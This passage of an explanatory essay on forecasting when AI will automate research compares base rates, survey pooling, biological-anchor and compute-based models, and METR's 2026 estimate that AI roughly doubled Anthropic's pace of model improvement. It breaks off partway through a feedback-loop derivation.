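Simon's prediction is a good argument for base rates. He knew the programs of his day as well as anyone, and his reasons for optimism must have seemed strong. A forecaster who knew nothing about computers but used Davidson's 1/300 would have given the prediction a 6% chance. Causal arguments are easy to invent and hard to check, and an expert who has spent years on one will struggle to notice what it leaves out. A forecaster who starts from a base rate has to justify each adjustment to it. This approach has also worked well for political and economic questions, where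 most events that seem imminent don't happen.

The methods can give quite different answers to the same question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI could, within the next few years, progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters gave this a probability of 8% and specialists in AI forecasting gave it 20%. The estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This was presumably the superforecasters' estimate, since the specialists started at 20%. If so, much of the disagreement may be about whether AI will reach that level, and less about what would happen afterwards.

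In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues for forecasting from causes. He accepts that extrapolation often works better for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks it can't do at all, there is no trend to extend, and forecasters tend to assume that future AI will be like present AI but better. He points to a table of AI's abilities that the computer scientist Andrew Ng published in 2016, which omits programming, mathematics and answering questions about a text. In an influential 2013 paper on which jobs computers could take over, Frey and Osborne expected computers to remain limited to tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules, but neural networks that learn from examples soon overcame that limit.

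Erdil's most detailed example is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% in ten years. Acemoglu took the share of work that language models could affect, about 20%, and multiplied it by the share of that work worth automating, 23%, and by the saving on each task. Erdil thinks the estimate is reasonable for slightly better language models. But it leaves out every task that AI will learn to do during those ten years, and he expects most of the economic gains to come from those tasks.

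Erdil's alternative starts from the brain, which shows that human-level intelligence is possible with limited resources. By his estimate, a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person has lived about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so learning to be an adult takes about 10²⁴ operations. AI companies passed that amount around 2023, but he argues that they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one, and physical limits suggest that doing so took less than 10⁴⁵ operations. AI developers had probably used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total. Erdil assumes that their search for such an algorithm is equally likely to succeed at any power of ten between what they have already used and 10⁴⁵. If they increase their total a thousandfold by 2030, they cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives a chance of 16% to 20%. He halves the 20%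 figure because the model may be wrong, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the real chance is significantly higher, because companies can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computation.

This calculation closely resembles Laplace's rule, although it also draws on the brain and thermodynamics. It treats each tenfold increase in computation as a trial, instead of each year, and uses evolution to set an upper limit. Its assumption that all powers of ten are equally likely reflects ignorance as much as Laplace's assumption about p does. The biology provides a reason to measure the search in computation, which is useful because it explains why the coming years could matter more than an average year since 1956.

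Erdil's historical examples all involve people who underestimated AI, but Simon overestimated it. A fair test would need a list of forecasts that weren't picked for being wrong. The choice of method doesn't determine the predicted date. Erdil himself has argued that human-level AI is decades away, and the LEAP superforecasters gave a slightly earlier AGI date than the experts did.

His way of dividing tasks between the methods still seems sensible, but it now assigns more of them to extrapolation. In 2016 there was no trend in AI programming to extend, whereas METR now has several years of data. A forecaster who gives the base rate the same weight as in 2016 is ignoring most of what has happened since. The LEAP superforecasters may be doing nearly that. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability is 2028, about 19 years before their date for AGI.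 Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would grow from eight hours to tens of millions of working years in that time. Unless they expect the trend to break, they must believe that success on such tasks is weak evidence of how well AI can do the rest of office work.

### Combining many judgements

Combining the answers of 1,580 people into one date requires several choices. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski took the median probability instead, which is less affected by extreme answers. He also merged the tasks and occupations questions and used more flexible curves, though the curves made little difference. The 50% date became 2073, compared with 2047 for tasks alone. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean.

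Another method, the geometric mean of odds, is more sensitive to small probabilities. If one forecaster gives 10% and another 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the second forecaster gives 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric one falls to 1.0%. That is an advantage only if the second forecaster can distinguish 1% from 0.1%. Adamczewski couldn't apply the method to the survey without altering the data, because many of the fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100%, and a single such value determines the result.

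A pooled figure also doesn't show how much respondents disagree. In the 2023 survey, many people put the chance that machines will be able to do every occupation by 2080 near zero and many others put it near 100%, so an average of 40% or 50% matches almost nobody's opinion.

Averaging works when people's errors differ. For any group of forecasters who each name a date,

(error of the average)² = average of (individual error)² − variance of the forecasts

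By this measure, the average is therefore never worse than the typical member, and its advantage grows as the members disagree more. Suppose one person says 2040 and another says 2060. If the right answer is 2050, their average is exactly right. If it is 2030, the average is 20 years too late, while the first person is only ten years too late. Both forecasts are too late in that case, and averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares.

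Surveying more people doesn't reduce the error they share. Suppose each forecast contains a shared error of ten years and a personal one of typically 20 years. One forecaster is then off by about 22 years, the average of 100 by 10.2, and the average of 1,580 by 10.0. Large shared errors do occur. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent to the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Problem around 2054. AI appears to have done so in September 2026.

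Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power are only partly independent, though Sarma and colleagues describe them as independent and find it reassuring that all three have shifted towards earlier dates. The AI researchers, the LEAP panel and the Metaculus volunteers all saw the same model releases and read about the same benchmarks, and Metaculus shows its users what the others think. Adding a group whose shared error was unrelated to the researchers' would improve the forecast much more than adding another thousand researchers. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would cut a ten-year shared error to about seven years, but it is hard to find people who know enough about AI to have a useful opinion and who formed it from different evidence.

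## Models of what drives progress

Erdil's calculation from the brain forecasts AI progress from one input, the amount of computation that companies use. Larger forecasting models combine several inputs. The modeller projects how much computing power a company will have, how many researchers it will employ and how fast its algorithms will improve, then uses equations to calculate how capable its AI will be each year.

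The classic argument for this approach is the Lucas critique. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that past statistical patterns are a poor guide once people change their behaviour. In a standard example, unemployment had for years tended to be low when inflation was high. But a government that raised inflation to create jobs would be disappointed, because workers and employers would come to expect the inflation and build it into wages. Lucas wanted economists to model what a new policy leaves unchanged, such as what people want and what technology can do.

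METR's trend is open to the same criticism. The time horizon grew steadily while companies multiplied their training compute every year. If companies run short of chips, electricity or money, a line fitted to those years will keep rising at the old rate because it doesn't include compute. The relation between compute and capability may still hold, and a forecaster who knows it can put in the new compute figures and get a new date. But that relation is also estimated from past data and can be wrong.

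### Biological anchors

The best-known early model of this kind comes from Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution.

Cotra began with the brain's computing power, using the same rough figure that Erdil later used. She then used biology to estimate, in six ways, the computation needed to train a transformative model. The lowest estimate, about 10²⁴ operations, is the number a brain performs by adulthood. The highest, around 10⁴¹, is the number performed by all our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution. She gave most weight to three estimates in between, which are for training a neural network about as powerful as the brain.

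Those three differ in what Cotra called the effective horizon length. As AI Futures Project quotes her, this is how much data, measured in seconds of experience, a model must process before it is clear whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that runs a company may not get it for years. If useful feedback takes a year instead of a second, training needs about 30 million times as much computation.

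Finally, Cotra projected AI spending, computing prices and algorithmic improvement, and used them to calculate, for each year, the chance that the largest affordable training run would be enough. The median date was 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, criticized the method in a 2021 essay. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that little can be inferred about how much one needs from how much the other needs, and that new algorithms could suddenly reduce the requirement. He also noted that 2050 was 30 years away, and that people have traditionally predicted human-level AI in 30 years. One of his examples was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by 2010. The AI Futures Project, in *AI Futures Model* (2025), views such forecasts more favorably. Ray Kurzweil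 and Shane Legg used similar reasoning around 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s, and the group thinks these forecasts have held up well compared with what most people believed at the time.

Later data contradict Cotra's assumption about how fast algorithms improve. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, which halves the computation needed every six or seven months. Over six years, Cotra's rate gives a roughly fivefold saving and the paper's rate gives about 1,800-fold. The paper's estimate is uncertain, but even the bottom of its 95% interval gives a 55-fold saving. In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. Her biological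 estimates remain untested because nobody has yet built a transformative model and measured the computation it required.

Several later models kept Cotra's accounting but replaced other parts. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* projects the same three trends but estimates the requirement by a different method. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, adds a loop in which investment buys compute, compute automates work, and the extra output pays for more investment. According to AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034. Davidson's earlier model gave 2040 when he built it, but gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer figures for compute and algorithms.

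### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project uses benchmarks instead of the human brain as its reference point. Its model, released in December 2025, measures capability by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a company trains an AI with ten times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, effective compute rises 30-fold.

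The first stage of the model predicts when effective compute will be high enough for an Automated Coder. The modellers project the company's compute and staff, calculate how fast its algorithms improve as a result, and compare the total effective compute with the required level. They first obtained that level from METR's trend by working out how the time horizon rises with effective compute, guessing the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and finding the effective compute at which the trend reaches it.

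The next stage concerns research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An Automated Coder makes experiments quicker to write, but running them still takes up chips. Once computing power is the bottleneck, a company gains more from choosing better experiments. The modellers originally assumed that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as a median researcher does. The time from an Automated Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher depends largely on how soon AI matches the research taste of the best people.

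Most of these quantities are unknown, so the modellers give each one a range. A computer picks a value from every range, runs the model forward and records the date of each milestone. After thousands of runs, the median forecast for a milestone is the date by which half of the runs have reached it. The spread of dates shows how much uncertainty in the values affects the forecast, but it doesn't account for mistakes in the equations. The AI Futures Project states that data support only some of the values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

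Changes to the equations have moved the forecast dates by years. With median settings, the group's earlier model put a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. About two years of the delay came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can code unaided. Another year came from projecting slower growth in compute and staff, one from counting the computation that experiments use, and one from new parameter values. Only about seven months of the whole shift reflected METR measurements that were lower than the group expected.

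Lifland also adjusted the new model's result, which was late 2030 for an Automated Coder. He forecast mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

### Three ways to set the requirement

By August 2026 the modellers were unhappy relying on the time horizon alone, because the target horizon is unknown and the dispute over acceleration is unresolved. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other ways to set the required level, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift.

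The revenue method assumes that the leading AI company's sales grow exponentially with the ECI. So far they have grown tenfold for every 15 points. The forecaster guesses how much a company would earn when it first has an Automated Coder, then works out how many more points it needs to reach that revenue. Suppose the company earns $50 billion a year now and the forecaster guesses $1 trillion. If the ECI rises 15 points a year and the past relation holds, the company gets there in 16 months. The modellers expect revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold, and at sixfold it takes 20 months. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company keeps for itself.

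The modellers trust coding uplift most. AI uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, so a coding uplift of 2 means that programmers get twice as much done. AI usually speeds up AI progress as a whole by a smaller factor, because research needs more than code.

The simple version of the method assumes that (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate. Subtracting 1 leaves only the part of the speed-up that AI adds, since an uplift of 1 means no help at all. The time to an Automated Coder is then

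months = D × log₂((U\* − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

where U₀ is today's uplift, U\* is the uplift at which a company could do without its programmers, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median values in August were 2, 20 and 5:

| Months from August 2026 | Uplift − 1 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 15 | 8 | 9 |
| 20 | 16 | 17 |
| 21 | 19 | 20 |

This gives May 2028. The choice of target affects this date less than it affects forecasts based on time horizons. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds only three or four months. One forecaster's 80% range for a superhuman coder's time horizon spanned eight doublings, and Lifland's extended to 1,200 years.

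However, the starting value is now very uncertain. A METR experiment found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, gave an average answer of 4. The formula gives September 2027 if it starts from 4 and spring 2030 if it starts from 1.04, a gap of 31 months, which is longer than Kokotajlo's whole forecast.

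The doubling time has similar problems. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that (uplift − 1) doubled about every two months. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since the first is a median among heavy users and the second is a geometric mean. The modellers lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the company's long-run trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, who felt that uplift was growing more slowly.

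One reader of the August post objected that no speed-up, however large, shows that AI can work without people. If AI does 95% of the tasks instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the work gets done 20 times as fast, but without people 5% of it would not get done at all. To deal with this, AI Futures Project assumes in the full model that AI will be able to do every coding task at some finite level of capability. This is plausible, but the uplift data can't show when it will happen.

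### What moved the dates in 2026

| 50% date for an Automated Coder | Before April | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Halstead | none | none | January 2029 |

The new data in April were METR's enlarged task suite and its results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The modellers also lowered their own estimates of the horizon's doubling time, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

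A calculation with a constant doubling time roughly shows how much each change contributed. Going from an illustrative 80% horizon of one hour to one of three working years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at 5.5 months each. Cutting the doubling time to four months saves 19 months, and then cutting the required horizon to one working year saves another six. The full model gives smaller savings because its doublings get faster.

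The shorter doubling time is based partly on data, since METR's new trend was steeper, and partly on judgement, since two colleagues drew different numbers from the same results. The lower requirement is based entirely on judgement. Nobody had measured what an Automated Coder needs, and AI Futures Project says it lowered the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive. That model therefore affected the forecast twice, by extending the trend and by lowering the requirement. Counting it twice is justified if it was more useful in practice than its time horizon suggested, but a forecaster who is simply impressed by a new model could easily do the same.

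The new evidence in August was mostly about uplift and revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the inputs for all three methods, and they share one projection of compute and algorithms. The modellers say they tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but that they could have favoured their existing views without noticing. Lifland did see the results of the simple uplift method before setting his values for the full one.

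Kokotajlo then moved the model's date one month earlier, because events seemed to be unfolding at about 75% of the speed of the *AI 2027* scenario. In April the group had estimated 65%. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, since the August comparison left out some older predictions.

The August forecasts also became explicitly conditional on AI development going as fast as technically feasible. Some of the modellers had already assumed this, so it is unclear how much the change moved their dates. The AI Futures Project published its next timelines update on 10 November.

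### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues built a much smaller model to answer the question that the Lucas critique raises about METR's trend. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that companies improve their algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute. Improvements may get harder to find. Writing A for the efficiency of the algorithms and E for the computation spent on experiments,

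rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That ratio settles down only when A^β grows exactly as fast as E^λ, so in the long run

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Algorithms therefore improve in proportion to the growth of compute. If companies divide their compute between training and experiments in a fixed ratio, and a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, then

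growth of the horizon = c × growth of compute

with c constant. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

The consequences depend on how far away the milestone is. Take the earlier example of a 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, and suppose that the growth of compute halves after two years:

| Target horizon | No slowdown | Slowdown after two years | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
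| One working year | 20 months | 20 months | none |
| Three working years | 26 months | 28 months | 2 months |
| 100 working years | 44 months | 64 months | 20 months |

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecasts, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. In these forecasts, compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. With that slowdown, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than the trend implies, because the 80% horizon is shorter to begin with, so more of its growth happens at the slower rate.

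One test of the link between compute and the horizon compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so they differ mostly in compute. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line over about four powers of ten in compute, and a common slope explained 91% of the variation within families. The line flattened a little at the top. If the flattening is real, delays are longer, and a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

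Adding human researchers to the equation hardly changes the result. By their rough estimate, halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A bigger problem is that the model excludes the possibility of AI workers improving algorithms quickly without more compute, so it is valid only until that happens, if it ever does.

The derivation also assumes that the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, but METR's later data suggest that the horizon has grown about twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period since 2019. Unless compute growth sped up by as much, c has changed. The faster horizon growth also means that the paper's absolute dates are probably too late, because its baseline is the seven-month doubling time. OpenAI's 2025 forecasts may also be out of date, and Halstead wrote in August 2026 that he expected more investment in AI than he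 had in December. The finding that distant milestones are delayed most depends much less on these details.

### More parameters than the data can pin down

Since 2019, compute, research staff and algorithms have all grown quickly together. One forecaster could attribute nearly all the growth in the time horizon to compute, another could attribute it to researchers with new ideas, and both could fit METR's trend perfectly. They would disagree only about what happens when compute slows and hiring doesn't, which is the case a model of progress is meant to help with. More measurements of the same trend won't show which forecaster is right. Comparisons within model families help because they vary compute while the algorithms stay fixed, but Whitfill and colleagues had only two families.

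The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, far more than the available data can determine. When the data don't distinguish between two values of a parameter, the result depends on the range the forecaster started with, which statisticians call the prior. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the model because the parameter for acceleration in the time horizon can by itself move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

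METR's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use the time horizon. The share f of AI research tasks that AI can do rises along an S-curve with effective compute E:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = v × ln(E/E₅₀)

E₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly more capability turns into more automation. METR assumed that f, the share of tasks AI can do, was between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. If f was 37.5% and 1/v is 3, effective compute must rise about 4.5 million-fold for AI to do 99% of the tasks. METR puts algorithmic improvement at fivefold a year and compute growth at 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If those rates stayed constant, the increase would take six years, until the start of 2032. The model lets the rates change, and its median date is also in 2032.

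Setting 1/v to 1.5 instead gives January 2029, and setting it to 4.2 gives mid-2034. Nobody has measured v, and METR calls its ranges educated guesses based on other timeline models and on asking around. One reader switched off algorithmic progress and still got 99% automation by 2045, just from the assumed growth of compute and the shape of the automation curve. The smaller model is easier to understand, but its forecasts still depend on its priors.

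METR concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification, and that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or is deliberately slowed. The first claim is fair but limited, because METR's model and the AI Futures Model share assumptions and should be expected to give similar results. The second depends heavily on what counts as reasonable. METR wanted to test its model against the years before 2026, but AI had automated so little research before 2025 that there was almost nothing to test it against.

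The August forecasts show how much room the priors leave for disagreement. Three colleagues used the same model and saw largely the same evidence, but their medians for an Automated Coder were more than two years apart. Their 90th percentiles were April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. These figures include adjustments made outside the model. Halstead, for instance, lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% because 70% felt too confident. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test such models as severely as climate models, by challenging their main assumptions and comparing their predictions with what happens.

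Modellers defend their approach by arguing that people who use simpler methods make the same assumptions while leaving them unstated. As the AI Futures Project points out, extending METR's line leaves out any slowdown in compute or hiring, any speed-up from AI doing research, and any change in how hard each doubling is to achieve. Anyone who extends the line is therefore assuming that these effects are zero or cancel out. With an explicit model, a critic can find the assumption that matters and change it, as METR did.

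This argument justifies building models but gives little reason to trust their dates. Writing an assumption down doesn't provide evidence for it, and a model with 33 settings has more places where a mistake could go unnoticed than a straight line does. The models are more useful for comparing scenarios, such as fast and slow growth in compute, than for predicting the year of a milestone.

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift than the time horizon if good studies had measured uplift every six months for several years. Two studies would not be enough to estimate the trend precisely. If two trials six months apart found that (uplift − 1) had doubled, and each measurement had a standard error of 20%, the one-standard-error range for the doubling time would be about four to ten months. With Kokotajlo's other values, that range would put an Automated Coder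 between 18 and 43 months away.

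## When AI speeds up AI research

A forecast that extends coding uplift at a steady rate leaves out the technological loop, in which AI helps researchers work faster, so the next models arrive sooner and help more. Economists have a standard equation for this loop, and since November 2026 there has also been a detailed outside study of a company where it may be operating.

### The feedback equation

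The equation comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. The compute model in the previous section used a version of it. Write A for the efficiency of a company's algorithms and R for its research effort, meaning researchers and everything they work with:

rate of change of A ∝ R^λ × A^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth of A ∝ R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ sets how much adding research effort helps, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is positive, a research team of constant size makes smaller percentage gains every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to AI and notes that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily.

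Now let AI do some of the research, so that R rises with A. Suppose R is proportional to A^s, where s = 1 means that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms also doubles the research effort. Substituting this into the growth equation gives

growth of A ∝ A^(λs − β)

Growth therefore speeds up if λs is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. Put another way, progress accelerates when

(λ/β) × s > 1

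The left-hand side is the strength of the loop. In this example λ and β are both 1, the first doubling of A takes 12 months, and the number of staff and the amount of compute stay fixed:

| Doubling of A | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 34 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 48 | 12 | 3 |
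| All five | 135 | 60 | 34 |

AI still helps a lot when s is 0.5, since without it each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and the fifth alone would take 16 years. When s is 1.5, infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. No real loop could keep the same strength forever, so it would have to weaken before then. The accelerating curve in *AI 2027* had the same mathematical form, but here the acceleration has a stated cause.

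Cunningham and colleagues call growth "self-sustaining" if it accelerates without any increase in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. In their model, even automating all AI research would not make growth self-sustaining if ideas got harder to find quickly enough. The mathematician I. J. Good was more certain in 1965, writing that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

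### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most of the quantities in the equation are company secrets, so forecasters paid a lot of attention to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for free.

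Thezvi quotes much of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

The unreleased models matter to the main measurement, the 1.9-fold growth rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of the ECI. thezvi points out that with only the public models, someone could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the trend had not changed. The scores of three more models that Anthropic trained internally between July and October make that argument hard to maintain. Taking other evidence into account, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified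 tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team disagreed about some of this.

Attributing the change to AI is harder than measuring it, because nobody can observe Anthropic in 2026 without AI. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. These statements are hard to reconcile with a single growth rate for the whole year. If AI's contribution rose while the total stayed at 1.9, the other causes must have shrunk by about the same amount. Otherwise, progress was still speeding up during the year and is now faster than the year's average.

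Outsiders can't examine this further. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with the full report would have had to use judgement. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that explaining what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

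An earlier episode suggests how much redaction can matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Both versions were accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

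### Twelvefold uplift, twofold acceleration

According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model reported in October that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the whole company had sped up that much, METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up would be far too low.

The "12 times" figure came from informal polls on Slack, and METR considers it very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a similar survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. It is also unclear what staff mean by "12 times". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict meaning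 for an earlier figure of four, under which Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it but having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings. The post says it is very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

But even a true twelvefold uplift would speed up the company much less, because labour is only one input to research. A standard result in economics is that if a company spends efficiently, a 1% increase in an input raises output by 1% times that input's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that share stays fixed, making researchers 12 times as productive multiplies research effort by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3.

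Algorithms are also only part of progress. Training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency perhaps threefold, so in logarithms compute supplies more than half of the growth in effective compute. METR found that this part had not accelerated. Suppose research effort speeds up algorithmic progress in direct proportion, while compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year:

| Uplift of researchers | Research effort | Overall pace of progress |
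|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 12 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |

These figures are rough. The calculation is based on salaries, so it leaves out that AI would also make the compute budget go further by picking better experiments. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, though, the gains are smaller. Still, the calculation shows how staff could feel 12 times as productive while their company progresses 1.5 times as fast.

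It also shows how large METR's estimate is. If the pace of progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's speed-up is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. To produce that through labour alone, researchers would have to be about 19 times as productive. Lifland and colleagues also warn that a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress is a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

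### Reasons to doubt the doubling

The estimate of 1.9 depends on the method of analysis and on whose models are included. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses of the Anthropic data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results understate how good its models were, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

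A related worry is that a company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while by adopting methods others have already found. Its scores would accelerate through this catch-up even if the field as a whole did not. But catch-up can't explain progress after a company takes the lead, and Anthropic's best models were at or near the frontier for much of 2026. If 1.4 is nevertheless the better estimate and AI accounts for 80% of it, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.3.

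According to Infobae, METR also acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Any error in the old rate distorts the ratio. If Anthropic's normal pace was 25% faster than the measured one, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.5, even with the same growth after October 2025.

The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which are also the tasks on which reinforcement learning works best. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could produce a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms, and the better algorithms make it more capable at that kind of work, while its other abilities advance at the old speed. This possibility is only a limited reason to expect slower automation of AI research, because research includes plenty of optimisation that a computer can check, and the feedback loop requires only the abilities that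 research uses. It is a stronger reason for caution when forecasting a broader milestone, such as the automation of all white-collar work.

Rising inputs are another possible explanation. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but companies have also spent far more on running AI for their own researchers. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. A share that has grown 100-fold must have started at 1% or less, and it can't grow 100-fold again. Some of the recent speed-up may therefore come from running many more AI agents, which is partly a one-off, and some from better agents, which could continue. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on internal AI use, so outsiders can't separate the two effects.

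These doubts mostly point towards a smaller number, but METR also lists reasons it could be larger. The measured acceleration may be too low if automating more research tasks is already speeding up progress further. METR also saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though its view changed several times during the study and it isn't confident in this finding.

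### Whether the loop sustains itself

Companies keep adding staff and compute, and even a loop below the critical strength of 1 amplifies that growth, so a doubled pace does not show that the loop has passed 1.

To see by how much, let n be the growth of research effort from outside inputs, T the growth of training compute, and G the growth of effective compute, which includes both compute and algorithms. Research effort grows by n plus whatever AI adds, which is s × G. With λ and β equal, algorithms in the long run improve exactly as fast as research effort grows, so

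G = T + n + s × G, which gives G = (T + n)/(1 − s)

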